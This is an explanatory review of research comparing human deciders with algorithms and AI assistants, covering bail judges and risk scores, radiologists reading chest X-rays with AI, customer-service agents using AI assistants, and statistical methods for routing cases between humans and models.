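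The better judges may have influenced defendants' behavior as well as predicted it. They set money bail 10 percentage points less often than the other judges. They ordered supervision before trial 13 points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often. If supervision and treatment improve defendants' behavior, part of the better judges' lead comes from the conditions they set. A weaker judge could then improve by setting similar conditions while still deferring to the score about whom to release.

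### A judge who did better than the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. A judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and release on a signature. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment.

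Randomisation partly solves the missing-outcome problem. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If fewer such people are released that way in one half, the difference must be people who received cash bail needlessly. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in needless bail between the halves without knowing which individuals received it.

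Seeing the score led the judge to agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and similarly finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The trial had no group of cases in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that following every recommendation could have produced. Even at best, it would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. When they counted only violent crime as misconduct, the score also made significantly more errors overall than the judge. Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues again find that replacing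 the judge with either system would make decisions worse.

The results probably differ mainly because this study does not hold release rates equal. In the cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. At those rates, a judge who assigned bail at random could make fewer errors than a score that ranked defendants perfectly. Suppose that 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime if released on a signature, which is about the rate in the data. The perfect score would recommend bail for all of them, but it would also recommend bail needlessly for another 31.5% of defendants, so it would be wrong in 31.5% of cases. The random judge would be wrong in about 28%, because about 24% of defendants would receive bail needlessly and about 4% would go free and commit a violent crime.

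D'Amour shows how release rates enter the comparison. Let R be the share of all defendants whom a decider releases, and F the share who go free and then commit misconduct. Let c be the harm of one needless detention or bail order, relative to one case of misconduct. The difference in average loss between two deciders is then:

*Difference in loss = (1 + c) × (difference in F) − c × (difference in R)*

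If the release rates are equal, the second term is zero, and the decider with less misconduct is better whatever the value of c. The comparison in the mid-Atlantic city therefore does not depend on how bad a needless detention is, but the one in Dane County does. For violent crime, the Dane County evidence favoured the judge if a needless bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, a needless bail order had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those values the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the score at any value.

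The studies also tested different scores, and some defendants in Dane County paid cash bail and went free, so the judge there was not choosing strictly between release and jail. The trial's single judge may also be good at the job, as some of the city's judges were. The trial gives a good reason not to let this score make the decisions at its present cutoff, but it does not show whether the judge would beat the same score if a higher cutoff limited cash bail to 25% of cases.

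Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the recommendation. When they counted any new crime as misconduct, their method selected only defendants with fairly high scores and a warning of violence. Following the recommendation in those cases would reduce errors by at least 0.4 percentage points, too little to make much difference.

### Whether misconduct is the right measure of a judge

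A judge might do badly on misconduct because she has other goals. She may care more about violence than missed court dates, or release a mother of small children despite a somewhat higher risk. Angelova and colleagues replied that the law allows these judges to consider only misconduct. They also repeated the analysis with other outcomes. The share of judges who did worse than the score was 76% for missed court dates alone, 89% for new arrests, 94% for new arrests for violence, and 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

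They then compared the judges with the score within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the score. Racial fairness does not seem to explain the result either. About a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct at more similar rates than following the score would have produced, but the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have more similar rates.

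The other outcomes address the worry about violence well. The comparison within groups addresses the worry about other aims less convincingly, because a judge's reasons can vary within a group. A judge who releases a parent with a 25% risk and detains a childless person of the same race and age with a 20% risk will look like a poor predictor even if she knows both risks exactly. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with such aims might not be mispredicting, though she would still be failing at the task the law sets.

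Some evidence suggests that judges respond to the possible personal consequences of their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This may be because judges expect less blame for a release that the algorithm recommended. Some overrides may therefore reflect fear of blame rather than a belief about the defendant, and fear of blame is no better a reason to jail someone.

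A more serious limitation is that comparing deciders at equal release rates cannot show how many people should go free. The city's recommendations would release 845 of every 1,000 defendants. According to the working paper's estimates, about 117 of those released would commit misconduct, compared with 147 if all 1,000 went free. Detaining the other 155 would therefore prevent about 30 cases of misconduct and jail about 125 people who would have behaved well. Detaining them is worthwhile only if a case of misconduct is more than four times as bad as a needless detention.

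The ratio is uncertain. Among the high-risk defendants whom judges did release, 29% committed misconduct. If that rate applied to all 155, detaining them would prevent about 45 cases of misconduct and jail about 110 people needlessly. To justify detaining them all, a case of misconduct would then have to be only about two and a half times as bad as a needless detention.

The money at stake depends more on how many people are released than on who they are. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the score at the judges' current release rates would save about $2.8 million a year in misconduct costs, using low estimates of the cost of each type of offence. Releasing everyone would yield about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, although misconduct cases would increase. A judge who defers to the score on which defendants are riskier still has to decide how much risk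 justifies jail.

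## Radiologists and customer-service agents with an AI assistant

Many of the bail judges could see a good risk score and still made worse decisions than following the score would have produced. Someone who keeps the final decision therefore needs to know how the system affects their own decisions as well as how accurate it is, and that effect can differ from person to person. If skill or experience predicted the difference, an employer could give the assistant only to those who would benefit. Studies of customer-service agents suggest this would work, but an earlier study of radiologists suggests it would not.

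### An experiment with 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The 324 cases came from Stanford University's health system. For each case, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture. The AI was an image-recognition model called CheXpert, which is about as accurate as qualified radiologists. It gave its own probability for each finding, without an explanation.

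Most of the radiologists read 60 cases each, 30 with the AI and 30 without. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read each of their 60 cases both with and without it, with two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the images.

The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. If the five put the probability of pneumonia at 95% on average and a radiologist says 80%, the radiologist's absolute error is 15 percentage points. The treatment effect is the radiologist's average error without the AI minus the average error with it, so a positive number means that the AI brought the radiologist closer to the five experts, who could be wrong themselves.

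The AI's effects on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points on a 100-point scale. The effects were small partly because there was little error to remove. Most findings are absent from most X-rays and radiologists rarely get those wrong, so their average errors without the AI ranged from only about 6 to 14 points. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points. The half of the radiologists who benefited more gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36, so the average effect was close to zero.

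Yu and colleagues then used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit more from the AI. The group predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the other group gained 0.09. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Skill, measured by a radiologist's error without the AI, did not reliably predict the AI's effect either, although the better radiologists were still better when everyone had it.

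The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, but when it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points. This suggests that they often failed to notice a bad prediction. AI errors this large were rare, affecting 371 judgements, compared with 176,130 where the AI was within 20 points. The difference in effect is a reason to decide which cases get AI assistance, rather than which people, if someone can predict where the AI will fail.

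### Allowing for luck

Most of the radiologists read only 30 cases with the AI and 30 without it, so an individual's measured effect is partly luck. To avoid exaggerating the differences between people, Yu and colleagues used a method called shrinkage, which pulls each individual estimate towards the group average. Noisier estimates move further:

*Best estimate = w × (own measured effect) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = V / (V + s²)*

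Here s is the standard error of the person's own result, and V is how much the true effects vary between people. Nobody can observe V directly, but the measured effects vary because of both real differences and noise. Subtracting the variation due to noise from the total variation gives an estimate of V.

Suppose an AI reduces error by 0.5 points on average, and V is 0.25. One radiologist's error rises by 1 point when she uses the AI, with a standard error of 1 point. The weight on her own result, w, is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the best estimate of her true effect is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5, a gain of 0.2 points. She should probably keep using the AI even though she did worse with it in the test. If the same result had come from four times as many cases, the standard error and w would both be 0.5. The best estimate would then be a loss of 0.25 points, and she should work without the AI. The range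 of −1.295 to 1.440 was calculated after this correction.

Luck causes a different problem when researchers ask whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI. In a simplified example, an AI has no effect on any of four radiologists. When they work without the AI, luck moves each radiologist's measured error two points up or down. Luck doesn't affect their readings with the AI.

| Radiologist | True error | Measured without AI | Measured with AI | Apparent gain |
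|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| D | 11 | 13 | 11 | +2 |

Without the AI, A and C seem to be the best of the four radiologists, and B and D the weakest. With it, A and C seem to get worse, and B and D seem to improve. A hospital might conclude that it should give the AI to its weaker radiologists, even though the AI has no effect. This is regression to the mean. People who stand out in one measurement have often had good or bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in the next.

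The remedy is split sampling, which measures skill on one set of cases and the effect of the AI on another. Suppose the four radiologists read a second set of cases without the AI, and good and bad luck cancel out, so that they make 9, 9, 11 and 11 errors. The hospital can still rank them by the first set, but it should compare their errors with the AI to their errors on the second set. The apparent gains are then all zero. In practice, luck would affect the second set too, but it would be unrelated to the ranking.

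The size of the false pattern depends on how much of the variation in measured skill is luck. Let u be a radiologist's true error without the AI, g the true gain from it, and e the luck in measuring u. A researcher who uses the same cases for both purposes will find that each extra point of measured error goes with this much extra gain:

*Slope = [Cov(g, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]*

Cov(g, u) measures the real relationship between gain and skill, and Var is the variance. The example has no real relationship, a true-error variance of 1 and a luck variance of 4, so the slope is 0.8. Using different cases removes Var(e) from the numerator. Var(e) remains in the denominator and makes any real relationship look weaker, so Yu and colleagues corrected for that separately.

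In the analysis that deliberately reused the same cases, each extra point of error seemed to add roughly 0.3 points of gain, a highly significant result. With split sampling, the relationship was still positive but no longer significant. Weaker radiologists may therefore gain slightly more, but the study gives no good reason to choose them.

Because there is no reliable way to predict which radiologists the AI will help, Yu and colleagues recommend testing each one with and without it on cases like those in the hospital where they work. Asking people whether the AI helps them is a poor substitute, because they can misjudge its effect. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial in which experienced software developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time but took 19% longer with it.

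### How radiologists misweigh the AI

Surprisingly, predictions from an AI about as accurate as the radiologists did not improve their performance on average, although information about the patient's history did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in the same experiment. They found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

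*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why independence matters with an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is just 6.5%, because healthy patients are so much more common. If both flag it using different evidence, the chance is 83%.

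Now suppose the AI reacts to the same shadow on the X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will put the chance at 83% and may start an unnecessary treatment. A doctor who ignores the AI when its evidence is different makes the opposite mistake, staying at 6.5% when the chance is 83%. The same doctor can make both mistakes by trusting the AI too little in general and too much when it agrees.

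Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually route each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both this study and Yu and colleagues' study, has since argued in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol for separating the roles of radiologist and AI. Agarwal and colleagues report the same two mistakes in an August 2026 version of their paper.

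*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports part of this account. In its experiment, people also gave too little weight to AI recommendations and too much to their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate. They gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate. People who underrate an AI may therefore use it better once they have seen its record, but they couldn't tell from that record when the AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

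*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists in ordinary hospital work use an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. As in the experiment, they differed widely in how they used it. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans were more likely to support them when they diagnosed an embolism the AI had not reported than when they rejected one it had reported. A radiologist therefore has better reason to overrule this AI when adding a diagnosis than when dismissing one.

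The same radiologists came to disagree with the AI much less often, and then the rate levelled off. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Yu and colleagues could not study such changes, because the radiologists in their experiment switched between working with and without the AI in random order.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the total effect of an assistant into two parts. The immediate effect comes with first use, and the habituation effect is the further change that comes with repeated use. Suppose a radiologist's error falls by 2 points when she first uses an AI. A month later, she has stopped checking its answers, and her error with it is 3 points higher than on that first day. The total effect is then a loss of 1 point, though a one-day trial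 would have shown a gain of 2. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes of this kind.

They also define a skilling effect, the difference in performance between someone who has been using the assistant and has it taken away and someone who never had it. If working with an AI changes how radiologists read X-rays on their own, their unassisted results in an experiment like Yu and colleagues' may not show how good they were beforehand.

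### Customer-service agents

In customer service, skill and experience did predict who would gain. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

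In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 34% for new and low-skilled workers and found almost no effect on experienced, highly skilled ones. They also found signs that the assistant spreads the best agents' methods to everyone else. This would explain why newcomers gain most. It would also explain why, as Lobentanzer notes, individual agents gained more on rarer kinds of problems, which they had less practice with.

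Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the difference in gains between new and experienced agents. A few difficult customers can make an agent look unskilled, but they don't change how long the agent has worked. Experience is therefore a safer predictor than a performance score that comes from the same data as the gain.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's AI assistant suggests what a customer's problem is and how to solve it, and the agent can send, edit or ignore the suggestion. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents out of 5,940, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year.

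On average, agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a scale of one to five stars. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems, such as permission to offer a larger refund.

The assistant's effect varied widely around the average. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 stars in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 stars in the highest. In the highest fifth, the share of customers who came back with the same problem also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

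The best agents did not seem to trust the assistant too much. They used its suggestions in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents worked. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the estimates suggest that using the assistant led the best agents to spend about 24% more time away from a given customer, in other chats. They also replied more slowly later in a chat, after the assistant's part was over. Several of these estimates are only borderline significant.

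The best agents also did not seem any better than the others at recognising poor suggestions. They used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched the problem they eventually recorded and 15.5% of those that did not, while the lowest fifth of agents used 40.4% and 37.0% respectively. More skilled radiologists may likewise be no better at judging the AI.

### Whether the best agents really did worse

Ni and colleagues ranked the agents by the same ratings that they used as the baseline for measuring improvement. An agent who was lucky with customers before the experiment is more likely to be in the top fifth, and her ratings will probably fall even if the assistant has no effect. Split sampling is meant to avoid this problem.

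A randomised experiment makes this easy to correct for. Agents in the highest fifth who did not get the assistant should have been just as lucky, so their ratings can be used to measure how much of the fall would have happened anyway. But the equations that Ni and colleagues give adjust only for each agent's usual level, the day and a few features of the agent's recent work. They do not let the ratings of unassisted agents change differently in each fifth. The estimated effects are also close to the simple change in assisted agents' ratings.

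| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Before | During | Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Third | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

By a rough calculation, luck would account for about a fifth of the variance between agents' average ratings before the experiment. Agents had about 40 ratings each, and individual ratings vary so much that an average of 40 has a standard error of about 0.3 stars. The highest fifth started about 0.8 stars above the average, so their ratings would fall by about 0.15 stars through luck alone, which is almost exactly how much they fell. The lowest fifth would rise by about 0.2 stars, much less than the actual 0.8. This calculation probably understates the effect of luck, because agents with very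 few ratings are the most likely to end up at either extreme.

The estimated effects of using the assistant are another reason for doubt. Agents used it in only some of their chats, so Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using it in every chat by scaling up the effect of having access. Their estimate is a gain of 2.1 stars for the lowest fifth of agents and a loss of 1.5 for the highest. Added to the agents' earlier ratings, these changes would put the lowest fifth at about 4.3 stars and the highest at 2.5. An assistant that helps only with the start of a chat seems very unlikely to reverse the ranking so completely.

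Some of the evidence for a decline does not depend on ratings. The best agents' customers came back more often and waited longer for replies, though a lucky month with easy customers could have made these agents' earlier figures look unusually good too. Ni and colleagues also say that their results hold when they rank agents by other measures, such as speed. These findings and the small decline in quality that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among the most skilled agents make some harm to the best agents plausible, though it is probably much smaller than 0.28 stars.

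### New information and misuse

Amin and colleagues' model offers an explanation for why skill predicts the gain in customer service but not in radiology. They prove that, for squared error and several other common measures of loss, the effect of an assistant on a person's expected loss has two parts:

*Gain = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly*

The value of the new information is how much the AI's output would reduce the loss of someone who already knew what this person knows and used the output perfectly. It can't be negative, because a perfect user could ignore the AI. The loss from using the output badly is how much worse the person's actual decisions are than the perfect user's. An assistant does harm when this loss exceeds the value of the new information.

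To see how this depends on skill, Amin and colleagues consider a person who has to estimate a number and who makes the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Let h be the precision of the person's own information and a the precision of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If the number itself has a variance of 1, the expected squared errors are:

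*Person alone: 1/(1 + h)*

*AI alone: 1/(1 + a)*

*Person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = 1 + h + a*

The last term in the third formula is the penalty for overlap. Suppose the AI has a precision of 1. A novice has a precision of 0.5 and already knows 20% of what the AI can offer. An expert has a precision of 3 and already knows 80% of it. The results below are rounded to three decimal places.

| | Loss alone | Value of new information | Cost of misuse | Loss with AI |
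|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.667 | 0.211 | 0.009 | 0.464 |
| Expert | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.264 |

The AI cuts the novice's loss by almost a third and slightly increases the expert's. The expert counts more of the evidence twice than the novice does and gets almost nothing new from the AI. The pattern is similar in customer service, where newcomers seem to learn from the assistant what the best agents already know.

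Radiologists differ less in this respect. All of them have years of training, and they look at the same X-ray as the AI. If the overlap is high for everyone, the AI can add little even for weaker radiologists, and its effect depends mostly on how badly each person uses it. Someone who reads X-rays well may not be good at weighing predictions, so skill at reading X-rays may not help much to predict who gains. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies measured the overlap. Weaker radiologists may instead have more to learn from the AI but misuse it more, so that the two effects roughly cancel out.

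The model fits the Alibaba experiment less well than it seems to, because it describes a single decision in which someone misjudges the evidence, while Ni and colleagues think the best agents lost time and attention between chats. An assistant can disrupt people's work even if they weigh every suggestion correctly.

The model also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is, although Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give it too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a newer model in which people vary both in how much they trust the AI and in how well they recognise overlap. In the example above, if the expert treats the AI as only half as precise as it is, this distrust limits the double-counting of evidence, and the loss with the AI falls from 0.264 to 0.249, very slightly better than working alone. If the novice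 does the same, useful information is wasted and the loss rises from 0.464 to 0.488.

In the example, the best arrangement changes as the AI improves. The expert should work alone while the AI's precision is below 2.4. Between 2.4 and about 3.2, the expert does best with the AI's help, and above that the AI does better alone. If the overlap were more than 87.5%, the expert and the AI together would not do better than both of them separately at any level of precision, so one of them should always work alone. This is close to Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give most cases to one or the other. The novice does best with the AI's help until the AI's precision reaches 1.5, after which the AI does better alone.

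These limits come from people misusing the AI. A perfect user with any information the AI lacks would always do better than the AI alone, however good it became. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise when they and the AI are relying on the same evidence, and training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Such an assistant could score worse on a standard accuracy test and still help an expert more, so an employer choosing between two assistants should compare how well its staff do with each.

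## Chest X-rays on which doctors know more than the algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues advise hospitals to give each X-ray either to a radiologist or to an AI. To follow this advice, a hospital has to know which X-rays the radiologist will read better before anyone has the diagnosis. Comparing radiologists with the AI on one kind of patient after another would turn up many differences that are due only to chance. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a more direct search, which is to collect cases that the available models cannot tell apart and then check whether doctors can.

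### Cases that look alike to every model

Suppose two patients have identical X-rays, and a doctor correctly picks out the one with a collapsed lung. A model whose only input is the X-ray must make the same prediction for both. If doctors succeed more often than chance across many such pairs, they must know something that isn't in the X-rays. In practice no two X-rays are identical, so Alur and colleagues group X-rays whose differences don't help the models predict the disease.

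Let X be the recorded data and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Let F be a class of models that the analyst chooses, such as all the models a hospital could buy. A set of cases S is α-indistinguishable if every model f in F satisfies:

*|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that within S, no model's predictions covary with the disease by more than a small tolerance, α. The models may correctly predict that the disease is common in S, but they barely help identify who in S has it.

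A multicalibrated partition assigns every possible case to exactly one of the sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ, each of which is α-indistinguishable. Once we know which set a case belongs to, the models' predictions add almost no information.

Such sets are easy to find when F contains only a few models. The analyst can group cases for which each model gives nearly the same output, since an output that barely varies within a set can hardly covary with anything there. For a large class of models, the analyst can train a predictor in steps until no model in F improves much on it among cases with the same score, and then treat those cases as a set. With both methods, the set depends only on recorded data, so a hospital can place a new patient in a set before anyone knows the outcome. The hospital needs outcomes only for past patients, to test whether doctors' judgments predicted the disease within each set.

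Suppose one set contains 100 patients, 60 of whom have the disease, and every model gives all 100 the same score. A doctor diagnoses the disease in 60 patients, 48 of them ill and 12 healthy. If her diagnoses were unrelated to the disease, we would expect 36% of the patients to be both ill and diagnosed (60% of 60%). The actual figure is 48%, so the covariance between her diagnosis and the disease is 0.12.

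The models can do no better than give every patient in the set a 60% chance of disease, which has an average squared error of 0.24. With the doctor's answer, the chance becomes 80% for patients she diagnoses with the disease (48 of 60) and 30% for the others (12 of 40), and the average squared error falls to 0.18.

Alur and colleagues' main theorem guarantees an improvement of this kind. Let D be the doctor's answer, and let γ + βD be the straight line that best predicts Y from D within a set S. For every set in the partition and every model f in F:

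*E[(Y − γ − βD)² | S] + 4 Cov(Y, D | S)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))² | S] + 2α*

In the example, γ is 0.3, β is 0.5 and α is zero. The left side is 0.18 + 4 × 0.12², or about 0.238, just below the models' 0.24. The guarantee holds however complex the models in F are, but a model outside F could do better. If the doctor's answers don't covary with the disease in some set, β is zero there and the prediction doesn't depend on them.

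The theorem is about how informative a doctor's answers are, and an informative doctor can still be wrong more often than the models. Suppose a more cautious colleague diagnoses disease in only 20 of the same 100 patients, and 18 of those 20 are ill. He is right about 56 patients (18 ill and 38 healthy), while predicting disease for everyone would be right about 60. His answers are still informative, because 90% of the patients he diagnoses are ill, compared with 52.5% of the rest. The hospital would make more errors if it relied on his diagnoses alone, but it could use them to improve its estimates.

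### The X-ray experiment

Alur and colleagues tested eight image-recognition models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The models were trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Researchers had already run them in a 2021 study on 500 other X-rays, which eight radiologists had also checked for five findings. The majority view of five of the radiologists was treated as the correct answer, and the other three radiologists and the models were judged against it.

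The main analysis concerns atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Over all 500 X-rays, the three radiologists and the eight models performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference in their Matthews correlation coefficients (the correlation between a reader's yes-or-no answers and the truth).

Alur and colleagues found sets of similar cases by grouping X-rays for which the eight models gave similar yes-or-no answers. One of the two resulting sets contained 148 patients (29.6% of the total), and every model predicted atelectasis for all of them. This set meets the definition exactly, with α equal to zero. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had atelectasis and 42 did not.

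| Reader | Atelectasis correctly found (of 106) | Correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 72.3% |

All three radiologists' answers correlated better with the truth than any model's. This takes little skill, because a reader who gives every patient the same answer scores zero on this measure, and anyone with some information will score higher. Radiologists 1 and 3 each got one more patient right than the models did, and Radiologist 2 got nine fewer.

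The radiologists did have information that the models lacked. Of the 35 patients in this set whom Radiologist 1 cleared, 51% were free of atelectasis, compared with 21% of those whom Radiologist 1 diagnosed. Giving these X-rays to Radiologist 1 would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 17 real cases, so the hospital should keep the models' answer if missing a case is even slightly worse than a false alarm. It could still use the radiologist's doubts to decide which patients need another test.

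The results were similar for two of the other four findings, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). At least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. The results also looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there was too little data to be sure.

The study treated the majority view of radiologists who read the same images as the correct reading. Some of what the three radiologists knew may therefore have been how their colleagues tend to read a difficult X-ray, rather than what was wrong with the patient.

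Alur and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what doctors can add, since these radiologists saw only the X-ray and a doctor at the bedside knows more. But whatever the radiologists noticed was in the image, so a better image model could learn to detect it too, though it would still lack what a doctor learns by examining the patient. The eight models date from 2021 or earlier, and Alur and colleagues accept that a richer class of models could make the human unnecessary. If a newer model could separate some of the 42 healthy patients from the 106 ill ones, the set would split, and the hospital would have to repeat the test on the new sets.

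In Alur and colleagues' second experiment, people looked at photos of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing group of human participants. But among photos that the model scored alike, the human guesses still predicted success. The model used only 33 recorded features, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling, while the humans could see the whole photo.

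### The best routing rule

Computer scientists use the name "learning to defer" for the problem of learning from past cases which new ones to send to a human. The best possible rule is simple to derive when all errors are equally bad. Let x be the recorded data for a case. If a model gives the answer y, its chance of being right is P(Y = y | x), so it should give the most probable answer. If the human gives the answer H, the chance of being right is P(H = Y | x). Let r(x) be 1 if the rule sends the case to the human and 0 if it does not. The chance of a correct answer is then:

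*r(x) × P(H = Y | x) + (1 − r(x)) × maxᵧ P(Y = y | x)*

The rule can choose r(x) separately for each x, so it does best by always picking the larger of the two probabilities. It should send the case to the human when:

*P(H = Y | x) > maxᵧ P(Y = y | x)*

The human should get the case if their chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer. If the model is 70% confident, the case should go to someone who is right on 75% of such cases, but not to someone who is right on 65%. Low confidence alone doesn't justify involving a human, who may find the same cases even harder. The model's confidence also has to be accurate. If a model is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will keep cases that should go to a human.

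The right-hand side of the rule describes an ideal model, which assigns each answer its true probability given the recorded data. By Recht's argument about formulas, a human with only the same data cannot beat it. Suppose the 100 patients in the earlier example have the same recorded data. Someone who knew only that data could expect to be right about at most 60 of them. The doctor was right about 76 (48 ill and 28 healthy), which she could do reliably only with private information, such as how the patients were breathing.

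However, private information also makes routing harder. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that some routing errors are unavoidable if the human's advantage depends on facts unavailable to the router, the program that assigns each case to the human or the AI.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of a group of patients. A doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of those who bring a relative to describe their symptoms and 55% of those who come alone. Half of the patients bring a relative, but nobody records this. The doctor averages 75%, so the best rule based on the records gives every case to the model. If a receptionist recorded who came with a relative, the rule could send those patients to the doctor, and overall accuracy would rise to 87.5%, assuming the model is equally accurate for both groups.

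### When a combination can beat both parties

Routing gives a case entirely to one party, but people often give some weight to both. Donahue and colleagues work out when such a mixture beats the human and the algorithm alone. As before, aᵢ and hᵢ are the algorithm's and the human's losses in regime i, and A and H are their overall losses. Let wᵢ be the weight on the human's view in regime i, and w̄ the average weight. The mixture's loss in that regime is aᵢ + wᵢ(hᵢ − aᵢ), and averaging over the regimes gives:

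*Combined loss = A + w̄(H − A) − Cov(w, a − h)*

If the algorithm is better on average, the mixture beats both parties when:

*Cov(w, a − h) > w̄(H − A)*

The left side is what the mixture gains by giving the human more weight where the algorithm does comparatively badly, and the right side is what it loses by giving weight to the party that is worse on average. If the human gets the same weight everywhere, the covariance is zero and the mixture cannot beat the algorithm. A mixture also can't beat both the human and the algorithm if one is at least as good as the other in every regime.

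Combining a human's and an algorithm's predictions can help even when both find the same cases difficult. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, with two equally common regimes, the human's losses are 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse in the first regime, but the algorithm does much better than the human there, and the human does much better than the algorithm in the second. Giving the human a weight of 0.25 in the first regime and 0.75 in the second produces an average loss of 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the human alone and 0.50 for the algorithm alone.

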